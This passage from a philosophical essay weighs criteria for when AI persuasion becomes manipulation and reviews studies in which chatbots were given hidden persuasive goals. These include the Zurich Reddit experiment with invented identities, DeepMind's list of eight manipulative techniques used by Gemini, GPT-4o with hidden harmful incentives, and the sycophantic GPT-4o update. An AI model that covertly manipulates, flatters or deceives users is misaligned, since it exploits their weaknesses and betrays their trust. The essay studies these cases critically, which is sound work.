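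Whitfield's requirement is weaker, because the manipulator needs only plausible deniability. Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, discusses political devices that depend on it, including dogwhistles, which are remarks that carry a second meaning for part of the audience. A candidate who explained a dogwhistle's second meaning to everyone would defeat its purpose. The mother's guilt trip also fits fairly well, since she could say that she was only describing her feelings. But a boy who has asked for a phone every evening for a month can't plausibly deny that he wants one, and the pressure would be no weaker if he put his demand in writing. The encyclopedia raises a similar doubt about whether nagging and peer pressure depend on deniability. Whitfield seems to have identified an important kind of political manipulation rather than a feature of all manipulation.

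Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, suggest a subtler defence. A person might know in one sense that an app is manipulating her but fail to know it in another while she is absorbed in using it. Many people, for example, could explain how a shopping site's countdown timer works and still hurry to beat it while shopping.

The openness criterion is of little use in Announced Push, where the assistant describes its tactic just before using it. The user knows that it is influencing her, how, and why, so if openness were enough, she would have no complaint. The announcement does make the case better than a secret version, because it gives her a chance to leave, but she may be halfway through a tax form and need the assistant's help to finish. The assistant has told her what it is about to do without asking whether she minds. The criterion also clears Unwelcome Arguments, because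 everyone in that conversation knows what the assistant is trying to do.

### Whose aim counts

The discussion so far has assumed that an assistant has an aim to disclose. Most philosophers think that manipulation requires intention. Marcia Baron illustrates this with an odd apology, in which someone says he is sorry for manipulating a friend but didn't realise he was doing it. If such an apology makes no sense, and if language models have no intentions, then a model can't manipulate anyone by itself.

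One answer is to treat the model as a tool and look for the person using it. This works well when somebody has written an instruction. In the basic income experiment, Velez and colleagues told the chatbot what to argue, and DeepSeek and Anthropic, which had built the underlying models, had no part in that aim. A participant couldn't have learned the purpose of the remarks from either company's statement of its values, because the aim that mattered was the deployer's. For the same reason, the mattress shop with the secret instruction can't satisfy the criterion by pointing out that the model's developer is neutral about mattresses.

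The tool view is less helpful when no one chose the result. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, summarise two proposals for such cases. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement, such as social media recommenders, emerges from the whole arrangement, rather like collective action, and can't be traced to any individual's intentions. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors suggest that we might speak as if machines could manipulate us, even if they can't literally do so, and ask what purpose the concept of manipulation should serve.

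Kate Manne thinks people can manipulate others unwittingly, and Klenk's account of manipulation in terms of indifference to reasons doesn't require a plan to mislead. If either is right, an assistant could manipulate a user without anyone having an aim to hide, and checking whether the aim was open wouldn't reveal the problem.

It helps users to know why an answer is slanted. If the deployer's instructions explain the slant, the deployer should disclose them, at least in outline. If the developer rewarded the model in training for keeping people in conversation, the developer should disclose that aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* notes that training on people's preferences can inadvertently reward agreeable answers that reinforce what users already think. Even if nobody intended such a tendency, a developer who has measured it can still tell users about it. A developer who knows about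 the tendency, profits from it and keeps quiet is in much the same position as one who intended it.

Users often can't work out why a chatbot is pushing a subject. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Anyone could see that Grok was pushing the subject, but users couldn't tell from the text alone whether an instruction, an accident of training or an intruder was responsible.

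### The experiment on Change My View

On 26 April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview told members that researchers at the University of Zurich had been experimenting on them. The debating forum had 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025). The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that it used dozens of accounts.

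404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, or someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter. For some comments, another language model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their earlier posts so that the reply could be tailored to them.

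Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but thought the subject important enough to justify it.

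The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop the researchers from publishing. According to the moderators, the ethics commission of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences formally warned the principal investigator. The university replied that blocking publication was outside its remit and would be disproportionate, because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. BGR quotes Reddit's chief legal officer as calling the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university later said it would tighten its ethical review.

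The researchers had described their setting as one "where people ask for arguments against views they hold". This defence relies on the request criterion and is fair up to a point, but members had asked to hear from other people.

Suppose one of the comments had contained an argument against inheritance tax and no claims about its author. A member could have judged the argument on its merits, and she had invited its immediate aim. She would still have had a complaint, because the forum had promised her an exchange with people. If she spent an evening on her reply, she probably hoped that somebody would read it and perhaps reconsider. The wrong seems real but fairly small.

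The invented identities are much worse. When someone says he works at a shelter and has seen the effects of a policy on the people there, his experience is part of the evidence. Made-up experience is therefore like the made-up figures in Invented Statistics, and a human who told the same lie would be equally at fault. The profiling is in between. Members know that others can read their old posts, but few would expect a model to infer their ethnicity and politics from those posts to choose an approach. Using the profile to find an objection a member would care about is milder than using it to choose an identity she would trust.

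None of these faults is a hidden aim in the simplest sense, since everyone knew that the comments were meant to change minds. But members did not know about the further aim of measuring how well AI could do it. Persuaders don't have to disclose all their further aims. A barrister may take a case for the money, and the jury doesn't need to know. A reasonable rule would require persuaders to disclose any further aim that might well lead the target to refuse. Using people as research subjects is such an aim. The researchers could at least have contacted the forum's moderators first, since the moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand.

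Undisclosed AI can also harm people who never encounter it. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A member who now suspects every moving personal story has been harmed, even if every story she reads is true.

### Whether disclosure weakens the influence

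Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino argues that they saw an AI's position as fixed and therefore saw little point in trying to change it.

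The finding may not carry over from exercise to politics, because people may defend their political views harder than their exercise routines. If it does, the Zurich team's concealment might have made members more inclined to argue back, and a label reading only "written by AI", which discloses the influencer's identity but not its aim, could leave users more open to influence.

A much fuller disclosure had the opposite effect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that identified manipulative tactics during the conversation, highlighted the wording and explained the hidden incentives behind it. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without the interface. They also rated the advice as more biased and the model as less ethical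 and reliable.

The interface revealed tactics and incentives together, so the result doesn't show how much disclosing the aim alone would help. In earlier interviews with 12 volunteers, one said they had felt pushed without knowing how until the labels appeared, which suggests that naming the tactics helped. The researchers knew what to disclose because they had given the model its hidden objective. In a commercial product, the deployer would know the objective but would have little reason to disclose a harmful one. The paper also cites earlier research in which disclosure backfired, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

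Velez and colleagues compared stealthy persuasion with open persuasion, although the two conditions differed in more than disclosure. Their 3,160 participants first used the chatbot platform for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of basic income whenever it found a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The stealthy persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

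The stealthy chatbot's main problem was a lack of opportunity, so these results don't establish that openness makes persuasion stronger. The chatbot could raise basic income at most once in a relevant session, and the subject never came up with 40% of its users. Even if the whole effect fell on the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations, but those people mostly saw a few passing remarks, not a sustained argument.

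A side experiment is closer to Slanted Summary. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they instructed either to present the subject favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slant can evidently have a lasting effect when the user has raised the subject, as people do when they ask for a summary.

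### Protection and respect

All these experiments concern whether disclosure protects people from unwanted influence. Whether it respects them doesn't depend on how far their opinions move. Suppose a member of Change My View learns that a comment came from an AI, argues back less as a result, and ends up more persuaded. The disclosure hasn't protected her, but it has respected her right to decide whether to spend her evening on the conversation.

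A measure can also protect users without respecting them. A filter that silently deleted every manipulative sentence from an assistant's answers might protect users better than any label, but they wouldn't learn who had tried to influence them or why. A developer who cares about both protection and respect has reason to label AI-written messages even if the labels don't reduce persuasion, but no reason to think the labels make the messages safe.

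Respect also depends on when the disclosure comes. A later correction can undo much of a false belief, as the debriefing did for people argued into conspiracy theories in the study by Costello and colleagues, but it comes too late for anyone to decline. The Zurich researchers told the moderators about their experiment only after the members had taken part.

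## Exploiting biases and weaknesses

The user in Announced Push has a complaint even though the assistant hid nothing from her, because it exploited a weakness. In 1978, the philosopher Joel Rudinow made weakness central to one of the earliest definitions of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rudinow first says that a manipulator uses deception, pressure or some supposed weakness of the target. He then drops pressure as a separate category, because he thinks it is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. His final version mentions only deception and "playing upon a supposed weakness". The word "supposed" means that the manipulator only has to believe the weakness exists, so someone who flatters a man he wrongly thinks is vain has still tried to manipulate him.

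The exploitation criterion keeps the second half of this definition, but covers only weaknesses in the target's judgement. One of Rudinow's own examples therefore falls outside it. A man pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through the pretence, but hospital rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in on those grounds. He seems to have manipulated her by exploiting a weakness in the rules, even though her judgement is sound.

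### What counts as a weakness

In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill defines a weakness as a trait or disposition that makes someone likely to fall short of certain ideals, in a way that typically isn't in her interest. The ideals include having true beliefs and feeling emotions that suit the situation. In one case, Janice's father makes her feel so guilty about a holiday in Brazil that she cancels it. In another, she has embezzled money, and he makes her feel so guilty that she returns it. Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation. Guilt suits an embezzler, so in the second case the father isn't relying on a weakness in his daughter.

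A persuader can exploit a weakness that nearly everyone shares or one particular to a single person. In another of Barnhill's examples, a homeowner bakes cookies before an open house because the smell makes visitors more inclined to buy. The homeowner doesn't need to know anything about any particular visitor. Barnhill also imagines a vice-president who gets an insecure president to approve torture by telling him that he is the kind of man who makes tough decisions. On Barnhill's view, an adviser who truthfully says that looking tough will help the president win re-election isn't manipulating him, although the resulting policy is the same.

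Grief and loneliness are different because they are temporary, and people can experience them without having anything wrong with them. A widow may normally be a careful shopper, but the day after her husband's death, an undertaker can use her grief to steer her to the most expensive coffin by asking what her husband deserved. Barnhill allows for such "contextual" weaknesses and adds that a manipulator can create one by changing the situation. Cass Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment that suggests how a company might do this. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw, and those who saw fewer negative posts then wrote fewer themselves. A company that can make people slightly sadder by changing what they see could then sell them products meant to relieve sadness.

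Exploiting a personal weakness or a passing state is usually worse than exploiting a common bias. Anyone can learn in advance that a low monthly price may hide high fees, but a man won't find a warning about his own wish to seem tough in a consumer guide. People also tend to reveal such things in confidence. Users often tell an AI assistant about bereavements, debts and quarrels because they want help, and it would betray their trust if it used what they said to sell or persuade. European law bans some exploitation of vulnerability, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

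### The surgeon's choice of words

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. The two statements mean the same thing, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation if they hear the survival rate. Psychologists call this a framing effect. It looks like a flaw because a patient's choice can depend on which of two equivalent descriptions they hear.

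The surgeon exploits this flaw if she gives the survival rate because she wants the patient to agree, but not if she gives it out of habit, even though the wording may still affect him. If she wants him to agree because she sincerely thinks the operation is best for him, her choice of words is a nudge, a term Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced for subtle, non-coercive influences meant to get people to make better choices.

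Defenders of nudges often argue that influences of this kind are unavoidable. The surgeon has to describe the risk somehow, and even if she gives both figures, one must come first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and it may as well be the fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a packed subway car and is bound to bump into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse him for pushing his rival off the train on purpose.

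The reply defeats the argument from unavoidability but does not show that deliberate framing is wrong. Jones harms his rival for his own benefit, whereas the surgeon may be trying to help. Jones could also have simply stood still. A surgeon who knows about framing effects cannot forget them, and choosing her wording by coin toss would not show her patients much respect. A better rule is to choose the wording that helps the patient understand. She could say that of every 100 patients, 90 survive and 10 die. This gives both outcomes, and people generally understand frequencies better than percentages. An AI assistant explaining a medical risk can do the same with almost no extra effort, so it has little excuse for giving only the figure that favours one choice.

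### Levy's argument that nudges give reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that framing effects show a flaw. In The Philosophers' Magazine, he describes reasoning as the capacity to respond to information according to how strong a reason it provides. Quick, automatic processes often do this. People who stick with the default pension plan seem to take the default as an implicit recommendation, and a speaker's choice of frame also conveys information about what she thinks. Giving weight to recommendations is sensible. Levy concludes that a well-designed nudge gives people a reason and doesn't bypass their reasoning.

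An experiment by Aberegg, Haponik and Terry (2005) illustrates the disagreement. When lung specialists read about a patient, 54% ordered a CT scan. When they read that another doctor had already ordered one, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers saw this as a bias in favour of leaving things as they are. But a colleague's decision is some evidence that the patient needs a scan, so a specialist who takes it into account may be reasoning well.

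Levy accepts that automatic processes go wrong when they receive misleading information, but says the same of slow, conscious thought. People tend to accept an invalid argument, such as "All elephants have big ears; Dumbo has big ears; therefore Dumbo is an elephant", if its conclusion is true. Both arguments and nudges can be manipulative when someone designs them to mislead.

If Levy is right, whether an influence exploits a weakness depends on whether its cue is a good reason for the response the influencer wants, not simply on whether it works quickly or goes unnoticed. The surgeon's "90% survive" may convey an honest recommendation, but the same words convey a false one if she earns a bonus for each operation and privately thinks this one is pointless. The revised criterion also explains why Barnhill objects to the cookies at the open house but not to a bakery that puts fresh cookies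 by an open window. The smell is good evidence about the bakery's cookies but no evidence about the house.

This makes the exploitation criterion clearer but less independent, since it now relies on a view about which reasons are good. It also does not answer some objections to nudges. A patient can ask what an open recommendation is based on, but may not know there is anything to ask about if the recommendation is only hinted at. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well while someone nudges them, but points out that a designer can use that good reasoning for the designer's own ends. A supermarket that makes its most expensive coffee the default profits from its customers' reasonable belief that defaults are usually all right.

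Influencers can also use biases to produce true beliefs. Grundmann's *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* discusses nudging people who do not respond to evidence. Suppose an assistant gives up arguing with a man who thinks the moon landing was a hoax, and slips the truth into answer after answer because repetition makes claims seem more credible. He ends up with a true belief, but the repetition is not evidence for it and would have worked about as well for a falsehood. On the exploitation criterion, he has a complaint, although many people would think it minor compared with the benefit of being right.

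### Fear of missing out and a mother's loneliness

In Announced Push, the assistant uses a fear of missing out that has nothing to do with whether the policy is good, and announcing this doesn't make the fear any more relevant. Fear of missing out can be reasonable. If a grant scheme closes on Friday, a user who hasn't applied has something to miss, and an assistant that tells her so is helping her. But a policy doesn't run out, and her support for it is worth no less on Tuesday than on Monday.

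Letter to a Mother is similar. Sunstein's list of possibly manipulative acts includes a father who urges his adult child to visit by saying that he raised the child for years and may not live much longer. This is heavy-handed, but his age is a real reason to visit him, whereas a mother's loneliness is no reason to vote for anyone. The same sentences about her loneliness might be kind if her son were inviting her to move nearer to him. In a letter about an election, they can work only if she confuses wanting to please him with having a reason to vote his way. He also knows her weaknesses because he is her son, which makes the letter worse than a campaign leaflet that tried the same thing on every pensioner in town.

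The criterion is less convincing as a complete account of wrongful influence. Slanted Summary relies on the user's trust, but trusting an assistant to give the neutral summary one asked for isn't really a weakness. Unless politeness counts as a weakness, Unwelcome Arguments doesn't exploit one either.

Some exploitation also seems innocent. Parmer reports several examples from Sophie Gibert, including playing on someone's ego in a negotiation and getting inside an opponent's head in a game. Gibert thinks these are not even pro tanto wrong. A defender of the criterion can say that chess players and negotiators have accepted that their opponents will look for weaknesses. That is plausible, but the defence then relies on something very like a request. The defence also works less well for another of Gibert's examples, a shop that hires attractive staff to increase sales, because customers have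 agreed only to look at the goods.

### The smoker and the locked drawer

Of the acceptable cases, Quit Coach is the hardest for the exploitation criterion. Well-founded fear and proportionate guilt pass, as they did under the use-of-reasons criterion, but flattery and excessive guilt do not. In a comparable case from Barnhill, a nurse gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill counts this as manipulation even though it is good for the patient. By the same standard, the coach exploits the smoker's weaknesses, and only the smoker's request could excuse it.

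People often exploit their own weaknesses, and nobody objects. A smoker who locks his cigarettes in a drawer and gives his neighbour the key is counting on his own laziness. Employees reluctant to save more of their current pay will often sign up to save part of their next rise, because they never see their take-home pay fall. Someone who chooses such a plan for that reason is nudging himself. He decides what he wants, picks the weakness to use and knows how the plan works.

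If people may do this to themselves, it is hard to see why they may not get help. The neighbour who keeps the key doesn't wrong the smoker, and neither does a friend who agrees to tease him whenever he lights up. Exploitation normally uses a person's weakness to make him act against his own judgement, but here it is used to help him follow it. This depends on his having asked. If the neighbour had taken the cigarettes unasked, she would have replaced his judgement with hers, even if she was right about his health.

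The smoker understood how the locked drawer would work when he bought the lock, but an AI coach can find new ways to influence him. In the second week it may discover that he responds best to hints that his wife is losing respect for him, a weakness he never offered and may not know he has. The comparison with self-nudging therefore supports the coach only while it uses weaknesses that the smoker chose or would readily have chosen. It could ask him before trying a new one. Asking might spoil a surprise, but guilt and fear rarely depend on surprise, and he is hardly managing himself if he doesn't know how he is being influenced. Even if he agrees, he can change his mind later, as the earlier discussion of Ulysses requests explains.

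### Flattery on request

Suppose a user finishes her first novel and types, "Tell me it's good." She may want an opinion or comfort. If she wants comfort, she is asking the assistant to influence her through her insecurity, and the criterion against exploiting biases and weaknesses would seem to forbid much ordinary kindness.

Few people would accept that. Greenspan notes that we more often endorse some manipulation in close relationships, such as cheering up a friend. Cohen holds that using non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities is manipulation but usually harmless, because social life depends on it. Sunstein thinks it would be rigid to condemn a person for complimenting a spouse who isn't looking especially good. In Barnhill's example, the vice-president flatters the president to get a policy approved, whereas a friend who says "You'll be fine" before an exam isn't trying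 to get anything.

The novelist's request can excuse some exaggeration if she knows she is getting encouragement and will treat it that way. It excuses much less if she plans to resign from her job in the morning based on the answer. She would then be treating encouragement as an assessment, and flattery would mislead her much as the one-sided page misleads the user in Slanted Summary. An assistant that can't tell which she wants can praise what is actually good in the chapters, say that finishing a novel is an achievement, and offer a frank critique after she has slept.

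The novelist's request may also be less free than the smoker's. The smoker asks to be made to feel guilty because he has decided to quit, and his susceptibility to guilt helps him do it. The novelist may be asking because of her insecurity. If she comes back every night for the same reassurance and feels worse each time it wears off, her requests are better evidence of the insecurity than of what she would choose on reflection. Refusing her the first time on these grounds would be insulting. But by the thirtieth night, a friend would probably mention the pattern, and an assistant that can see it should too.

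An assistant can also become flattering without any particular user asking for it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update days after releasing it because the update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and later said the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A thumbs-up for flattery is a poor substitute for a request for it. A businessman who approves of a reply that calls his plan brilliant probably does so because he believes it. If he learned that the model would have praised almost any plan, he might well take his approval back. The novelist who asks for encouragement can enjoy it while knowing what it is, but the businessman's approval depends on not knowing, so it can't count as permission for the flattery. His approval also affects other people, because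 ratings from users who enjoy praise help train a model that everyone else has to use.

### Measuring manipulative techniques

Google DeepMind's study by Akbulut and colleagues, published in March 2026, measured how often a model uses techniques of this kind and whether they work. It counts exploiting biases and misrepresenting information among the ways of subverting a person's reasoning. The researchers looked for eight techniques:

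- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The study consisted of nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then either talked to the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of one-sided cards. The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told it to use manipulative techniques with some participants, while with others they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by giving up part of a bonus payment for a donation or a trial of a food supplement. The charities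 and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of the techniques when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only a goal. A second language model counted the techniques, after the researchers had checked its judgements against those of people. They did not count techniques in the finance or health conversations. The lower figure is more worrying for ordinary products, because a deployer who writes "get members to renew" and never mentions fear or guilt may still get replies that appeal to them.

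More manipulation did not reliably produce more persuasion. On policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, the instruction to manipulate helped strengthen views people already leaned towards, but made no significant difference to how many reversed their view or invested their bonus. In health, where the model did worst, the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences than either the version with only a goal or the cards. The version with only a goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference.

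The results for individual techniques were also mixed. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning others and making people doubt their surroundings correlated with more change in belief. But the model may have turned to guilt mostly when a participant was already resisting, so the correlation doesn't show that guilt fails. It is also weak evidence about how guilt would affect a smoker who has asked for that kind of appeal. No version of the model argued openly for its goal, so the study can't show how manipulation compares with honest advocacy.

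In light of these results, it seems right for the exploitation criterion to cover failed attempts as well as successful ones. If it covered only influence that works because of a weakness, an assistant that tried guilt on someone and failed would have done nothing objectionable. But the mother in Letter to a Mother has a complaint against her son even if she votes as she always meant to. Rudinow's definition covers attempts, and Akbulut and colleagues count the attempt itself as a harm.

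*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports a 2026 experiment in a setting closer to everyday use. Each of its 1,035 British and American participants chose a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot, on a topic such as investing, privacy or loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive and a set of manipulative tactics, which could include flattery, guilt and fear of missing out. The incentive was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, or meant to benefit people. In half of these conditions, the model also received a profile of the user. In the paper's illustration of the danger, a user says she has no one to talk to, and the chatbot uses both this passing state and a personal trait, her introversion, when it offers to be the one place she comes to.

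Participants' beliefs moved by about 16 points out of 100 on average. This average counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden incentive, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. Participants whose chatbot had a harmful incentive were about twice as likely to move towards the harmful belief, which is a better indication of that effect, although the paper doesn't specify the comparison group. The researchers measured beliefs only right after the conversation, and some of the change may have faded by the next day.

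The researchers also ran several existing tests for manipulative or unethical language on every conversation. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). Language models that read the transcript and predicted the change directly did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Adding the participant's personality and background did not consistently help. A developer might learn from the existing tests how often its assistant tries guilt or flattery, but would have to ask users what they believed before and after to find out whether they had changed their minds.

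## How well each criterion matches people's judgements

The likely judgements on the eight test cases were guesses about how most readers would react. Nobody has surveyed people on these exact cases, but psychologists have studied similar judgements for more than a decade, mostly about nudges.

### Support for nudges

In *American attitudes toward nudges*, Jung and Mellers (2016) asked 800 Americans about five pairs of policies. One policy in each pair gave people information, and the other set a default. For organ donation, one policy told people applying for a driving licence about the benefits of becoming a donor, while the other made donation the default. Support ranged from 82% to 88% for the informational policies and from 39% to 61% for the defaults. The gap was widest for organ donation, at 82% against 39%. Respondents also saw the defaults as a greater threat to autonomy.

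This fits the use-of-reasons criterion, since information gives people something to assess. But a default also puts people who do nothing on the donor register, whereas a leaflet leaves them off it, and respondents may have objected to that result more than to the method. Giving information didn't always win support. In a smaller survey of 250 people, only 26% supported a government website that would let people track their own spending and bills, and 51% opposed it. Their comments showed that many didn't trust the government with the data.

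Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, compared conscious and subconscious influence more directly. Each of their 2,775 American and Canadian respondents read about one scheme, such as a company cafeteria that either labelled all its food with nutritional content or moved the crisps and chocolate somewhere less convenient. They rated how much the scheme would make them favour that company. People preferred the conscious version in every setting except productivity at work, or four of the five. However, this result excludes everyone who saw the scheme differently from how the researchers had described it, including half of those who read a subconscious version. With these people included, the preference was clear in only three settings.

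The study also measured something close to a request. Before reading about the scheme, respondents said how much they could use help with that kind of decision. Those who wanted help liked the schemes better in every setting, whether the influence was conscious or not. Wanting help reduced the preference for conscious influence only in the eating setting. But wanting help is not the same as asking for it, and the researchers could not randomly assign people to want it.

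Both studies varied the means of influence but not whether anyone had asked for it. They still count against a strict request criterion, because people seldom ask for nudges but often approve of them. *Do Europeans like nudges?* cites a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans in which strong majorities in both countries supported a wide variety of nudges.

### Control and trust

The psychologist Magda Osman has studied how much control people think they keep when something influences them. In two experiments, with 198 and 100 participants, people rated how far real-life examples of influence worked through the unconscious and how far the behaviour remained under conscious control. They rated conscious control higher than unconscious influence in political contexts, but lower in therapy. People usually choose therapy and rarely ask for campaign messages, so an influence that people seek out can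 still seem to work largely outside their control. But the examples differed in many other ways, and participants did not rate whether the influence was acceptable. For *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, 961 people of 46 nationalities described their own experiences of suspected manipulation, which makes the examples realistic but even harder to compare.

*Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy* (Niker, Reiner and Felsen, 2018) comes closest to varying both the request and the means. In one story, someone persuades the reader not to vote for the mayor, with or without giving reasons. The persuader is either a close friend who shares the reader's worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview is unknown. In the other story, a health centre's app promotes healthy eating by sending text messages with reasons or by flashing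 subliminal images of healthy food. The reader either uses the centre regularly and trusts its aims or has never used it. The analysis covered answers from 403 Americans for the voting story and 428 for the eating story, each of whom had read a single version.

People found influence less objectionable when it used reasons or came from a trusted source. In the voting story, reasons lowered the average objectionability rating by about 30 points on a 100-point scale, and a trusted source lowered it by about 14. In the eating story, reasons lowered it by about 14 points and a trusted source by about 22. People found subliminal images from a trusted centre somewhat less objectionable than reasons from an unfamiliar one. These results support Kamm's view that a feature's moral effect can vary with context.

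Niker and colleagues call the trusted sources "preauthorized", but people can share someone's worldview without asking to be influenced by them. A woman may trust her best friend's politics and still not want to hear the friend's opinion of the mayor over dinner.

### Deception and consent

Bromwich and Millum argued that Yadira's lie about refugee children made Dashawn's consent invalid. Most people seem to disagree with them about such cases. For *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) gave American adults short stories in which someone agrees to a proposal because of a lie, and asked whether that person had consented. In one, a woman who refuses to sleep with married men agrees to sleep with a man who falsely says he is single. On average, respondents rated her consent at 77 out of 100, but rated the wrongness of his behaviour at 85. The average rating for consent was 73 when a seller lied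 to homebuyers about termites, and about the same when a scientist lied to a volunteer about the purpose of a study.

Threats lowered ratings of consent much more than lies did. When a man got a woman to sleep with him by threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret, respondents rated her consent at 31, compared with 76 for a similar lie about being married. A different group, however, had judged the lie and the threat about equally wrong.

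Respondents also thought that agreement obtained by a lie made some moral difference. In another story, a surgeon operates on a patient's bunion during ankle surgery, knowing that she would refuse if she had to pay for it. Respondents rated her consent at 42 when she agreed after he lied about her insurance, and at 8 when she refused. They also thought he deserved less punishment for operating after she agreed because of the lie than after she refused.

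*Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2021) offers a partial explanation. It found that people treat consent as valid if the person is able to decide autonomously, even if she doesn't do so on that occasion. Whether she did decide autonomously seems to affect how wrong people think the act was.

These results suggest a second way to understand Invented Statistics. The earlier explanation was that the user's request never covered made-up figures. Many people might instead say that she did consent to being persuaded, and that the assistant wronged her anyway. That would be worse for the request criterion, because the assistant could then seriously wrong someone despite having a valid request. The comparison isn't exact, since the lies in Sommers's stories came before the agreement and the false figures came after the request. Sommers varied whether people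 agreed and how someone got them to agree, but not whether the influence they agreed to then worked through reasons, guilt or flattery.

### Judgements about persuasive AI

Experiments on AI persuasion, such as the one by Velez and colleagues, mainly measure how far opinions move. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) also asked whether the influence was acceptable. Each of their 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The researchers told one group nothing about the chatbot and showed another a label identifying it as AI. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included an order to hide its persuasive goal.

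The label alone made almost no difference. But participants who had seen the instructions rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than those who had seen only the label, and rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable. The conversation also changed their opinions about half as much.

The chatbot whose aim was most open got the worst ratings, but this doesn't necessarily count against the openness criterion, because the instructions also revealed that the campaign had tried to hide its aim. Participants in the other groups didn't know this, so they could hardly object to it. The ratings of the best-informed group are therefore the best guide to what people think of the campaign's conduct. They don't show which part of the disclosure people minded, because the researchers revealed the goal, the method and the order to hide the goal together.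 Although all the participants had agreed to take part in a study, none had asked the campaign to persuade them.

None of these studies varied both the means of influence and whether the person had actually asked for it. An experiment could do this with the smoker from Quit Coach. Half the readers would learn that he had asked for pressure, and half that he hadn't. Within each half, some would read a version where the assistant uses plain facts, and others a version where it uses guilt. If requests excuse guilt in particular, readers should judge guilt and facts more similarly when he had asked for pressure.

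### Scoring the criteria

Until someone runs such an experiment, the eight cases can only be scored against the judgements people would probably make. To make the criteria comparable, the table treats each one as a complete test, though few philosophers would defend any of them in such a strong form. Under the request, reasons and openness criteria, an influence is acceptable if it meets the criterion and objectionable if it doesn't. Under the exploitation criterion, it is objectionable if it uses a weakness in the target's judgement and acceptable if it doesn't.

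| Case | Likely judgement | Request | Use of reasons | Openness of aim | Exploitation of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested Brief | Acceptable | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Slanted Summary | Objectionable | Match | Match | Match | Mismatch |
| Quit Coach | Acceptable | Match | Partial | Match | Partial |
| Unasked Warning | Acceptable | Mismatch | Match | Match | Match |
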